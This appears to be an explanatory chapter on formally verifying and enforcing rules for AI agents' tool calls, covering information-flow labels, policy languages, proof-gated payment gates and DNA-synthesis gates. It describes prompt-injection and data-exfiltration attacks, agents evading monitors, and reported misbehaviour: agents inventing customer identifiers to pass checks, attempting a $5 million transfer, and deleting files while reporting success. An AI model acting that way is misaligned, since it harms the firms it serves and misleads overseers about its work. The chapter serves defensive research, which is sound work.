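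The translation is deliberately cautious. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing information from the first. This catches an agent that copies a secret into a harmless-looking report before uploading it. But searching every file for a word also counts as reading the secret ones, and the agent may then lose permission to do other things. In tests on coding and system-administration tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that it could fully trace, and wrongly interrupted 4.7% of harmless runs.

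The proofs apply to the abstract actions, and nobody has proved that the translation is right. Sistla and colleagues tested it with automatically generated commands and with an AI agent that tried to get around it. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version and in none against the third. The early versions had gaps, including in how they handled hard links, which give one file two names. The results are encouraging, but the translation has only been tested, so it remains in the trusted base along with the operating system's kernel.

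### Tools with proved contracts

The framework's proof controls which tools the agent can call, but the tools can have bugs of their own. To cover them, each tool needs a contract, usually written

$$\{P\}\;t\;\{Q\}.$$

If the precondition $P$ holds when tool $t$ starts, the postcondition $Q$ holds when it finishes. For a tool that pays an amount $x$, $P$ might be that the payee is a listed supplier and the account balance is at least $x$. $Q$ might be that the balance has fallen by exactly $x$ and the ledger has one new entry.

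If somebody proves that a tool's code meets its contract, the agent can use the tool freely without anyone having to trust the agent. The invoice script could be such a tool, because it already comes with a proof. The firm can't prove the bank's software this way, so the payment tool's contract would rest on an assumption about what the bank does with a request.

Developers mostly check contracts while the agent runs instead of proving the tools correct. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool's precondition before each call and its postcondition before adding the result to the agent's trusted records. This keeps bad results out of the records, but it can't reverse a payment already sent to the wrong account. Proving the code in advance could prevent that mistake.

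Some work on formally verifying tools has begun. Skills are add-ons that extend what an agent can do, and *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes three methods towards a mechanically checkable proof of capability containment for them. The published software includes a demonstration on one sample skill.

### What composition preserves

Contracts are useful mainly because they combine. If tool $A$ turns a state satisfying $P$ into one satisfying $Q$, and tool $B$ turns a state satisfying $Q$ into one satisfying $R$, then running $A$ and then $B$ turns $P$ into $R$:

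$$\frac{\{P\}\,A\,\{Q\}\qquad\{Q\}\,B\,\{R\}}{\{P\}\,A;B\,\{R\}}$$

Suppose $A$ looks up a supplier's account number and guarantees that it belongs to a listed supplier, and $B$ requires this before it pays. The verifier can then approve the pair without examining either tool's code again. The rule assumes that nothing else changes the state between the two steps, so it fails if a colleague removes the supplier from the list before $B$ pays.

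Invariants also hold under composition. If every tool keeps the bank balance above zero, then so does any sequence of those tools, by the same kind of induction as in the soundness theorem.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses contracts in this way to verify an agent's plans before the agent acts. The agent writes a plan with branches, and Dafny checks that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every route through it obeys the domain's rules. For common procedures, such as cancelling a flight, the agent can use a sub-plan that has already passed, and Dafny then uses only the sub-plan's contract. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed attempts when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

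Across 207 tasks, the agents never broke a formal rule, and their average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. Preventing violations required both verified plans and a monitor that checks each call during the run, because an agent can depart from its plan. When He and colleagues removed the monitor, one model broke the rules 12 times in 50 airline tasks. The guarantee assumes that the contracts describe the tools correctly. If a result contradicts a tool's postcondition, the system stops the run, because the proof about the plan no longer applies.

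A series of tool calls may break a rule even when each call is allowed on its own. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and e-mails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every call, but together the calls send confidential salaries out of the company.

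*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents that are each unable to reach a forbidden capability can sometimes reach it together. Three capabilities are enough, if the forbidden one requires both of the others. At the firm, one agent might be able to read the payroll and another to e-mail outsiders, and a leak requires both abilities. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) does show that if a combination of two skills is safe, each skill is safe by itself. Vetting skills one at a time can therefore rule out some unsafe combinations, but it can't establish that any combination is safe.

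The salary leak gets through because no tool's contract mentions where the data came from. Once the framework tracks this, the rule becomes an ordinary invariant. Jiang and colleagues give each piece of data $v$ a budget $B(v)$, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool $t$ combines inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$ into an output $y$, the output's budget is

$$B(y)=\text{Pass}(t)\cap B(x_1)\cap\dots\cap B(x_k),$$

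where $\text{Pass}(t)$ is the most that the tool allows for anything it produces. Suppose salaries may only appear on the user's screen, while public figures may appear there or go out by e-mail. A summary of both may then only appear on the screen, and the proxy blocks the e-mail. Since an intersection never adds anything, no chain of tools can give data a destination that one of its sources lacked, unless somebody explicitly authorises an exception.

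In tests with five models, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and the models still completed 96–100% of ordinary tasks. But the theorem assumes that each tool's description is correct and that the proxy can track the data as it moves. In one test, the system blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions, but only 27.3% when the descriptions were naive. Some of the remaining attacks went through scripts and shell commands, where the proxy couldn't track the data.

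Nobody can tell which of the things a model has read influenced a sentence it writes, so Jiang and colleagues take the tightest restriction on anything it has read and apply it to everything it writes afterwards. For example, an agent that has read the salary file can't e-mail anybody, even about lunch. Resetting the restriction at the start of each task reduced unnecessary blocks from 45% to 20% in a set of difficult harmless cases.

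### Harm in the text itself

Moon and Varshney's method does not cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation. Tests of Sankar and colleagues' checkpoint suggest how much this leaves out. In customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that did harm through the agent's reply succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without the checkpoint and 30.2% with it. In medicine, attacks meant to manipulate a diagnosis or get the agent to ignore an allergy often still succeeded, because the agent only had to write the wrong thing.

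Franco and Gershenson compare a person reading a chatbot's reply to an interpreter on an allowlist, because the chatbot can pass a harmful plan to the person as data. The comparison is loose, since a person can refuse to follow instructions, unlike a Python interpreter. But for the framework, showing text to the user is much like running a command, because both are actions with an argument that can contain almost anything. Tether can first try out a command in a disposable copy of the file system, but no framework can test a reply's effect on its reader this way.

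## Writing and enforcing rules for tool calls

A proved framework enforces its policy exactly, including any mistakes in it. The limits on payees and daily spending were fairly easy to write because they refer only to values the framework already stores. Other rules are hard to formalise even though they are easy to say, such as an owner's instruction to the accounts assistant, "Never send customer data outside the firm."

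Before software can enforce a rule for tool calls, someone has to decide what the rule means, translate it into logic and check the translation for mistakes. The software can then test each tool call against the rule.

### From a sentence to a formula

Taken literally, the rule forbids sending the reminder letter to the debtor, because the letter contains customer data and the debtor is outside the firm. It may also forbid using the assistant at all, because if the language model runs on another company's servers, every customer record it reads has already left the firm.

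The owner presumably wants neither result, and so has to say which outsiders may receive which data. The owner also has to decide whether "customer data" includes the month's total sales, which are calculated from customers' invoices. "Send" could cover e-mails, file uploads, web searches and even opening a web page, since the page's address can contain a customer's name.

Suppose the owner decides that a customer's data may go to that customer but to nobody else outside the firm, that monthly totals don't count, and that the model provider counts as inside. Let $C(v)$ be the set of customers whose data the item $v$ contains, $F$ the set of destinations inside the firm, and $O(d)$ the set of customers who own the destination $d$. The agent may send $v$ to $d$ if

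$$d\in F\quad\text{or}\quad C(v)\subseteq O(d).$$

A price list contains no customer data, so $C(v)$ is empty and the list can go anywhere. A reminder to Patel Joinery can go to Patel's address, unless it also mentions what Jones Catering owes. A table of all the debtors has to stay inside the firm.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) automates much of this translation. A language model reads the plain-language rule and a description of the agent, then writes a policy (a Python function that allows or denies an action) and the logical constraints that the function must satisfy. An example in the model's instructions, that the agent must not e-mail addresses outside the company, is close to the owner's rule.

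The system next looks for ambiguities and hidden assumptions and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading. A model then writes tests for the function and corrects the function until it passes them. Finally, Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints. If the proof fails, the model revises the function or the constraints and tries again.

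Letting the model revise the constraints brings back the risk that it weakens a rule to make a proof succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to check that the constraints express what the user meant.

### What the software has to track

The formula also needs a value for $C(v)$, which a tool call doesn't contain. For example, a request to upload a file gives the file's name and destination, but not whose data the file contains.

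Amazon's control layer for agents, AgentCore Policy, illustrates the problem. It sits outside the model and accepts or rejects each tool call, using rules in a language called Cedar. InfoQ (2026) explains that Cedar looks at one request at a time, so the same request always gets the same answer. This makes its decisions easier to audit and to reason about automatically. But no such policy can enforce the owner's rule, as an example adapted from Sistla and colleagues shows:

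| Step | Command | What the status report contains afterwards | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the status report to an outside website | No customer data | Allow |
| 2 | Copy the customer list to a temporary file | No customer data | Allow |
| 3 | Copy the temporary file over the status report | The customer list | Allow |
| 4 | Upload the status report to the same website | The customer list | Refuse |

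The first and last commands are identical. A policy based only on the current request has to treat them alike, so it either blocks a harmless upload or allows the customer list to leak. The two copies are harmless as long as the files stay inside the firm, so blocking the copies instead would stop a lot of ordinary work.

A stateful rule can depend on earlier events, such as what the agent has already done. Amazon has released Dogwood, a policy language for writing such rules. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes using them to fix the order of steps in a procedure, limit total spending in a session and require human approval for high-value actions.

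The firm could use a stateful rule that forbids uploads once the agent has accessed the customer list. That would stop the leak, but it would also block a later upload of the price list. A more precise rule has to track the data through the temporary file. According to Sistla and colleagues, rules over a log of events can do this only for a limited number of copies, because the log keeps no lasting label on each file.

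An information-flow rule uses such labels, much as ChainCaps used budgets to keep salaries out of e-mails. In Tether, the monitor for shell commands, every file and network address has a label, and each permitted action updates the labels in a fixed way. Applied to the owner's rule, an item $y$ made from $x_1,\dots,x_k$ gets the label

$$C(y)=C(x_1)\cup\dots\cup C(x_k).$$

After step 3, the status report therefore has the same label as the customer list, and the upload violates the formula. Adding more temporary files would not change this. Tether's experiments used four confidentiality levels, from public to secret, instead of sets of customers. But its proofs about how policies behave hold for any suitably ordered system of labels, including sets of customers.

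Tether also keeps a label for everything the agent has read, so, like ChainCaps, it blocks some actions unnecessarily. For example, an assistant that has read Patel's account could write to Patel but not to Jones until the firm starts a new session. Copying a file doesn't change this label, because the model never sees the file's contents.

The labels are only as accurate as their starting values, which Tether assigns by matching names against patterns. If someone exports the customer list under an unexpected name, the file gets the default label. Making everything confidential by default is safer, but then a person has to label every harmless file before the agent can send it anywhere.

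Labels can also miss information that an agent reveals without moving any data. If the agent uploads a weekly report only when no customer is in arrears, outsiders can infer from a missing report that at least one customer is. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether can't precisely rule out such implicit flows, because detecting them requires comparing several possible runs and Tether monitors only one.

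### Tracking data against prompt injection

Labels can also record whether data came from a trusted source, which helps against prompt injection. A design called CaMeL combines these labels with two separate models. One model sees only the owner's request and writes the plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted material, such as a supplier's invoice, but can't call tools.

An instruction hidden in the invoice therefore can't add a step that e-mails the customer list. It can still change a value that the second model extracts, such as the amount due or the account number. Because each value has a record of its source, a rule can block payment to an account number that appears only in the invoice. Like the known-payee rule in the NOMOS tests, this rule would also block some genuine bills.

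The separation works best when the request determines the steps, as in "Pay this invoice." With "deal with whatever is in my inbox," the agent has to read untrusted messages to find out what to do, and if those messages can determine the steps, much of the protection is lost.

The later *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) extends the tracking with a graph of how tool calls, results and messages depend on one another, so a rule can apply to data as it passes from one agent to another. Sistla and colleagues object that information-flow designs of this kind assume somebody already knows what each tool does. This assumption is reasonable for a payment tool but not for a shell command, so Tether observes each command's effects instead.

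### Checking the policy before use

A policy can easily contain mistakes that a careful reader would miss. Tether's benchmark policy, for example, has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. Software can search for such mistakes before the policy takes effect.

One common check is whether a new policy stays within an older one. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, includes a prover for this, which NVIDIA says uses formal logic to check whether an agent's permissions stay within boundaries the operator has set. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) applies the method to long-running agents whose permissions change as they run. It also points to earlier work at AWS that proved properties of access policies for cloud services.

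Suppose the firm's accounting service keeps invoices under "/invoices/" and customer records under "/customers/". The owner has set a limit that lets the agent read only the invoices. Partway through a task, the agent needs invoice 123 and proposes a rule that would let it read everything on the service. Let $N(x)$ mean that the new rule permits the request $x$, and $M(x)$ that the owner's limit permits it. The containment query is

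$$\exists x:\; N(x)\land\neg M(x).$$

In words, is there a request that the new rule permits and the limit doesn't? A solver treats the parts of a request, such as the host, the method and the path, as unknowns and searches for values that make the formula true. Here it finds a counterexample:

| Part of the request | Value |
|---|---|
| Host | The accounting service |
| Method | Read |
| Path | /customers/patel |
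| New rule | Permits |
| Owner's limit | Forbids |

The owner can see from the counterexample exactly what the proposal would expose, which is much more useful than the agent's explanation of why it needs access. If the agent narrows its proposal to "/invoices/123", no counterexample exists. The solver can prove this for every possible request, which testing requests one at a time cannot do.

OpenShell is adopting Cedar as its policy language. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives three reasons. The first is that comparing Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that always reaches the right answer. This may not be true of more flexible languages. The other two are that Cedar is an open standard and that it offers a path to rules about earlier events.

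A containment proof doesn't establish whether the limit is right. If every invoice page also lists the customer's other debts, the agent can read those too. Sistla and colleagues also point out that Cedar and OpenShell check actions one at a time, so they can't rule out the four-step leak.

Checking a rule that depends on history requires a proof about sequences of actions. Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants of Tether's benchmark policy, using a language model to write the proofs and Lean to check them. For example, data labeled "secret" never reaches a host outside the local machine and network, and an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data can't gain higher privileges. The proofs again use induction to cover sequences of any length.

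If no proof exists, the model can look for a sequence of actions that breaks the invariant. Suppose the firm's policy lets the agent upload anything from its scratch folder, because that folder normally holds only drafts. The agent could then break the invariant in two actions, by copying the customer list into the folder and uploading the copy. The exception looks harmless by itself, so a person reading 24 rules might well approve it.

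### Testing each call

Once the policy has passed these checks, the framework applies it to each call before the call runs. In VeriGuard, another language model reads the agent's inputs and outputs and extracts the values that the verified function needs. If this model extracts the wrong recipient, the function can approve an e-mail that the policy forbids, even though it applies the policy correctly to the values it receives.

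Even the example in Miculicich and colleagues' extraction prompt contains such an error, with one address for a recipient in its reasoning and another in its final answer. For a structured tool call, the framework can avoid this error by copying the recipient from the request. The language model is more useful for free text, where no program could find the values reliably.

AgentSpec uses a small language for runtime rules. Each rule responds to a particular kind of event, and the developer chooses whether the software blocks the action, records it or redirects the agent. Agent-C intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing a tool call. A solver excludes continuations that would break a rule, so the model produces a permitted call.

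The response to a violation makes a large difference to how much work gets done. Miculicich and colleagues compared five responses on Agent Security Bench, a set of tasks in ten settings with attacks such as prompt injection and false entries in the agent's memory. The results are averages over four kinds of attack, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
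|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

With no attacks and no defence, the same agent completed 61.7% of the tasks, so the best response did not reduce its completion rate on this benchmark. Other models lost some ability. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 99.8% to 85.1%, and GPT-4.1 from 70.1% to 57.1%.

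### Comparing the results

The next table lists VeriGuard's results alongside those of other systems. The figures for AgentSpec and Agent-C come from the survey by Dantas and colleagues. A dash means the cited work gives no figure.

| System | Test | Attacks or violations | Ordinary work | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGuard | Agent Security Bench, four models | No attacks succeeded | 57–85% of tasks completed, depending on the model | – |
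| AgentSpec | Agents that run code, control robots or drive | Prevented over 90% of unsafe code runs and all hazardous robot actions; driving fully compliant | – | Milliseconds per rule |
| Agent-C | Retail and airline tasks | GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% | GPT-5's task score rose from 66.1% to 70.6% | – |
| Tether | Recorded coding and system-administration runs | Blocked all 344 attacks it could fully trace | Interrupted 4.7% of harmless runs | – |

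The systems can't be ranked by these figures because each was tested on different tasks and attacks. The figures also don't show how much the formal methods contributed. On VeriGuard's benchmark, a language model that simply judged whether each action complied with the policy also stopped every attack, though agents using this check completed only 40–68% of their tasks.

Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time. The first draft of the policy cut the attack success rate from about 50% to 10%, and the rate reached zero before they added the formal proof. The proof may still help against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include, but these results can't show whether it does.

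Tether's comparison is more informative. Sistla and colleagues tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor that uses a language model, on the same recorded runs as Tether. With its default settings, Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and flagged 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy as text, it caught only 89.2% of the attacks but flagged 3.5% of the harmless runs. Both setups missed attacks hidden inside scripts, whose effects can't be determined from the command line. Tether detects those effects by running the script in a disposable copy first.

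The comparison favours Tether in that it covers only runs whose actions Tether can trace. Outside that set, Sistla and colleagues found that 28% of the runs on one benchmark and 22% on the other required understanding the content. For instance, a rule about where data flows can't detect an agent inserting malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit, but a language model could.

They also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so it may do worse on new kinds of work. On the other hand, many owners would want to know about 57 of the 74 false alarms, which were edits to protected files or connections to outside hosts that the task had not called for.

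Because Tether replayed recorded runs, its results don't show whether an agent would have found another way to finish after a refusal. Sistla and colleagues also did not measure the delay Tether adds, though they say their method of tracing commands slowed the experiments considerably. Of the six enforcement systems Dantas and colleagues compared, only AgentSpec's developers had reported a figure for the added time, and no study reported the effect on the length of a whole task.

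### How often each stage fails

Dantas and colleagues found problems in specification, verification and enforcement. Most of their main findings come from a single study, so the figures are only rough guides.

The survey calls specification the bottleneck. GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote valid syntax 96.1% of the time on the planning benchmark where at most about a third of translations had the right meaning. Leading models also wrote valid syntax more than 90% of the time in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. But for open-ended subjects, no study the survey covers reported an error rate in meaning below 10%. Even at 10%, a policy with 24 rules would contain two or three wrong ones on average. The newer models that translate textbook mathematics well may also be better at translating rules, but a firm's rules are usually vaguer than a textbook.

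Verification mostly fails because it can't handle long enough plans. According to the survey, existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while a long coding task may need hundreds. Checking is quick and clearly worthwhile when a workflow is fixed in advance. The tool AgentProof can check workflows of up to 5,000 steps in less than a second. Of the 18 workflows it examined, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule about human approval.

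In the study of agents handling customers' transactions, a monitor blocked most unsafe actions, but the agents still completed few tasks safely. The survey explains that when the monitor blocked the agents, they invented customer identifiers to get past the identity checks, and when those failed they invented others. The study used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and nobody has repeated it. But results on a separate benchmark were similar, with the best agent completing fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety constraint.

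Ordinary rules about which tools an agent may use, and in what order, don't catch identifiers that the agent has invented. Of seven systems that Dantas and colleagues compared, only Agent-C addressed this problem, and only partly. Rules about earlier events could help, and AWS lists preventing made-up data between tool calls as one of their uses. The firm's framework could accept a customer number only if an earlier lookup had returned it, which would block even a plausible invented number.

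That would stop the violation, but the agent might still keep guessing. VeriGuard's results suggest telling the agent which rule it broke, and Agent-C's suggest steering it to a permitted call. Agents kept working far better with either method than they did with plain refusal in the study of invented identifiers, but VeriGuard and Agent-C were tested on different tasks and with stronger models.

### Who writes the rules for a new task

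A firm can have a specialist write the rules for an assistant that does the same accounts every month, but a general agent gets tasks that nobody planned for. If the owner asks it to organise a trade fair, the rules for invoices don't cover which exhibitors it may contact or which files it may share with them.

Sistla and colleagues used the same 24 rules for every task on both benchmarks, but they used each task's description to set its file labels and lists of permitted hosts and folders. Someone has to do this for every new kind of task. Writing good general rules is also slow. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux.

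A language model could write the task's rules in seconds, but then the proof shows only that the policy matches the model's understanding of the task. Suppose the model takes "outside the firm" to mean any address that doesn't end in the firm's domain name, and writes both the function and the constraints on that basis. The proof succeeds, but a web designer who left last year still has an address at the firm, so the agent may send them the customer list. A second model might make the same assumption, but the owner would probably think of the designer.

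A model that writes rules during a task may already have read hostile text. An e-mail from a supposed exhibitor could say that the organisers require a list of past customers, and the model might add an exception that lets the agent send it. The developer can reduce this risk by having the model write the rules from the owner's request before it reads anything else. The rules will then sometimes be too narrow, and the agent will have to ask for more access later.

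People and models can also share the work. The owner or a specialist writes a fixed outer limit, the model writes narrower rules for each task, and a solver checks that those rules stay within the limit. The model's mistakes can still block useful work or allow something unwise within the limit, but they can't allow anything outside it. Tether's policy language supports this by letting one policy require another. A Lean proof shows that no rule or exception added to the first policy can allow a call that the second denies.

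The outer limit for the trade fair could include the customer-data rule unchanged. The agent could then book a stand and write to exhibitors, but it couldn't give the organisers a list of customers to invite. If the owner wants to share the list, somebody has to make an exception. This is called declassification in information-flow systems, and it changes an item's label so that the item can go somewhere new. Tether's benchmark policy did not need this, but a working firm would need it fairly often, for example when its auditors ask for a list of debtors.

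The owner should grant the exception to the customer-data rule through a channel that the agent can't use, and the exception should name the file and the recipient. If the agent could declassify data itself, the rule wouldn't protect the data from an agent that had followed instructions in a malicious e-mail.

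## Reserving proof for high-consequence actions

Writing exact rules for everything a general agent might do would often take longer than the work itself. But most of an agent's actions can't do much damage. If it words an internal note badly or searches for the wrong thing, somebody can correct the mistake the next day. An owner can leave such actions unproved and require proof only where an error would be severe or irreversible.

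High-consequence actions need a check before they happen. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that when a harm is irreversible and larger than a firm is willing to bear, detecting it afterwards is not enough, and the firm must either deny the agent permission or send the action through a separate process with its own authorisation.

The model's own caution is a poor substitute for proof. In one test in *AgentAbstain* (2026), three models, including GPT-5.1, tried to make a $5 million transfer, and only a lack of funds in the account stopped it. In another, Gemini 3 Flash permanently deleted a folder of documents, including an archive it had just made, and reported success. Newer models may pause more often, but that would not guarantee that they always pause when they should.

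### From a list of actions to a few gates

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the actions the agent can take.
2. Rank them by the worst loss each could cause and by how much of it the firm could recover.
3. For each action near the top, find the device or service it must pass through.
4. Fix the rule that this device or service will enforce.

Consider a wholesaler in Dublin with €400,000 in the bank and an agent that handles its purchasing:

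| Action | Worst loss | Can the firm undo it? | Where it must pass | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit stock records | A few days of wrong orders | Yes, from a backup | Stock database | No proof |
| Cancel an order | The supplier's cancellation fee | Partly | Ordering system | Limit on fees |
| Pay a supplier | The whole €400,000 | Rarely | Bank's payment service | Proof |
| Add an approved payee | Nothing by itself, but it makes payments possible | Yes, until a payment goes out | Payee register | Forbidden to the agent |

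*POLAR* (2026) gives a way to score the third column. An action keeps its full score if another action exactly reverses it, loses part of its score if the firm can only compensate for it, and scores zero if it irreversibly uses something up. For example, if cancelling a €10,000 order costs a 15% fee, the firm can recover 85% and loses €1,500. If the firm pays a fraudster, it may lose the whole amount.

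The last row of the table, adding a payee, is easy to overlook because it costs nothing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes and rates moving funds as irreversible. It places changing access permissions and creating sub-agents even higher on its scale, and such actions can weaken the controls on everything else.

Some actions will be hard to rank. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives borderline tools the higher risk label, because too high a label only adds an unnecessary check, while too low a label can expose a dangerous tool.

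### The payment gate

The wholesaler's gate holds the bank credentials, so the agent can't pay anybody without it. Suppose the agent asks to pay an amount $x$ to payee $p$ for invoice $v$, which refers to order $o$. As in the accounts assistant's policy, $L$ is the list of approved payees and $T$ the total already paid that day. The gate releases the money only if

$$p\in L,\qquad 0<x=\text{due}(v)=\text{agreed}(o),\qquad T+x\le 5000.$$

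It also requires that the invoice and order both belong to $p$ and that the firm hasn't already paid them. It takes these facts from the firm's records and ignores whatever the agent says about them.

The daily cap alone limits the loss over 30 days to

$$30\times €5{,}000=€150{,}000,$$

whatever the model does. This holds even if the agent is hostile and every approved payee is a fraudster. It requires only that the gate adds correctly, that nobody raises the cap, and that no money leaves by another route.

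If the cap applies per calendar day, the agent could pay €5,000 just before midnight and another €5,000 just after. A 30-day period that starts at noon also includes parts of 31 calendar days, so the agent could pay up to €155,000 in that period. Applying the cap to every 24-hour period, whenever it starts, solves both problems.

The other two conditions should keep the actual loss far below the bound, but they depend on more of the firm's records. If the agent can create orders, it can write one to match a false invoice, so somebody else has to approve orders. The cap also blocks genuine invoices that exceed it, so a person has to deal with one for €7,000.

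### Proof-gated actuators

A proof-gated actuator is a device or service that acts only on a request carrying a valid proof that it meets a fixed rule. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed such gates for DNA synthesisers, military drones, chip factories and nuclear weapons. They call the mechanism a "provable contract". Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, explains who does what:

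- People write the rule in a formal language.
- The AI proposes an action and supplies a proof that it obeys the rule.
- A small program on secure hardware or a blockchain checks the proof.
- The system carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

A second rule governs changes to the first, for instance by requiring a vote. If sensors detect tampering, the hardware erases its cryptographic keys. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker could exploit such self-destructive defences to disable a device.

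One proposal is to require proofs of safety at many points, so that an attack has to get past all of them. For example, a terrorist group designing a virus would need proofs to use the design software, run the AI on its chips, synthesise the DNA and fly the drones that spread the virus.

The wholesaler's rule hardly needs a proof from the agent, because the gate can look up the facts and do the addition itself. Proofs become useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose the gate must also ensure that the firm can still pay wages on Friday. The agent might have to find a workable schedule of payments and receipts, which the gate then only has to check.

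*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind for software agents. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, and every tool call needs a proof in Lean. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which may commit at most €2,000 including fees, send a passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7.

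For a call with input $i$, let $D(i,s,s')$ mean that the system may pass through state $s'$ if the call starts in state $s$, and let $C(s')$ mean that the contract holds in $s'$. For every starting state that fits what the agent can see, the agent has to prove

$$\exists s'\;D(i,s,s')\qquad\text{and}\qquad\forall s'\,\bigl(D(i,s,s')\Rightarrow C(s')\bigr).$$

The second part requires that no state the call may cause breaks the contract. The first part rules out calls the model doesn't cover, which would otherwise pass because the model lists no resulting states for them.

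In a sample session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays its agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no proof exists and the booking fails. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded answer. Later the agent follows an e-mail's instruction to send the passport to an unknown address, and that call fails too. Both calls fail without the Airlock having to detect the bribe or the prompt injection.

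Ciliberto and colleagues proved in Lean that the contract holds throughout a run, whatever the agent does. The proof assumes that the models of the tools are right, for example that a booking service never charges more than the stated maximum. The hotel ratings come from a language model that both sides accept, so a hotel could write its description to win a high score. A contract might also fail to require that the flight and hotel dates match. Ciliberto and colleagues leave practical evaluation to later work, so it is not yet known whether agents can find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough.

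Commercial gates have weaker requirements. Amazon's AgentCore Policy also stops forbidden calls before they run, but it does its own rule check and requires no proof from the agent. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) describes a system that also holds back high-value actions, but its "proof" is an exportable record of assumptions, approvals and results, not a theorem.

### The dispute over DNA synthesis

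A DNA synthesiser is a natural place for a gate because the machine is a physical bottleneck and releasing a virus is irreversible. The gate's rule is hard to write because a fixed list of forbidden sequences won't include a newly designed pathogen.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed-safe AI, argues that a broader rule against harmful sequences is infeasible. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A sequence can also do harm in other ways, for instance if someone uses gene editing to insert it into human cells.

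Nora Ammann replies that the gate doesn't need to predict the illness. A virus has to enter people's cells to infect them, so a verifier could compare every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair would let the virus in. Each comparison covers a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair would let the virus in, it can't infect people. The rule would also refuse some useful gene therapies, because they need to enter cells too.

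Ammann would relax this rule by stockpiling antibodies against the proteins it flags and refusing only sequences for which no antibody can be found. She accepts that the whole plan is too hard for current technology.

Dickson's argument shows that nobody can predict the full effects of an arbitrary sequence, but a guarantee doesn't require such a prediction, just as the thermostat's proof didn't require the exact switching times. Ammann's reply shows what a sound overapproximation might look like, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one, because predicting whether two proteins interact is itself difficult.

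A hypothetical example shows how accurate the predictions would have to be. If a virus has 10 kinds of protein and human cells display 5,000, the verifier must check 50,000 pairs. Even if it wrongly flags only one harmless pair in 100,000, it will reject about 39% of harmless viruses. If it misses one dangerous pair in 100, it will pass 1% of the viruses that enter cells through a single pair. The rule also does not cover toxins, crop diseases or Dickson's gene-editing example.

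A lot of research could be lost as well. A critic who had declined to co-author the 2024 paper set an exercise in a comment on *Provably Safe AI*, a summary of a discussion between Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro. The exercise was to specify a biology lab that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on securing DNA synthesis.

Dickson also points out that, with any physical gate, a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes. Ciliberto and colleagues use remote attestation to let the parties verify which software the Airlock is running, but a synthesiser also has pumps, valves and wiring that somebody could alter. The critic who set the lab exercise offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would make even a provably unpickable mechanical lock by the end of 2026.

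### Harm from many small actions

A gate that checks each action separately can approve actions whose combined risk is too large. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents, each with a limit of $50,000 per purchase, at a firm willing to risk an unrecoverable loss of $250,000 a day. A price alert prompted many of them to buy at once. Every purchase passed its own check, but the firm's exposure averaged 2.4 times its daily limit, and with 1,000 agents it was 48 times the limit.

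A shared ledger solved this in the simulation. Before each purchase, it reserved a cautious estimate of the loss the firm couldn't recover, and it refused purchases once the reserve ran out. Exposure stayed at about half the limit. All routine purchases before the rush went through, but only 14% of the rush did. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small payments, the separate gates passed all of it and the ledger passed $459,000. Halting the agents once losses reached the limit worked much less well, with exposure reaching 2.2 times the limit if losses were reported late.

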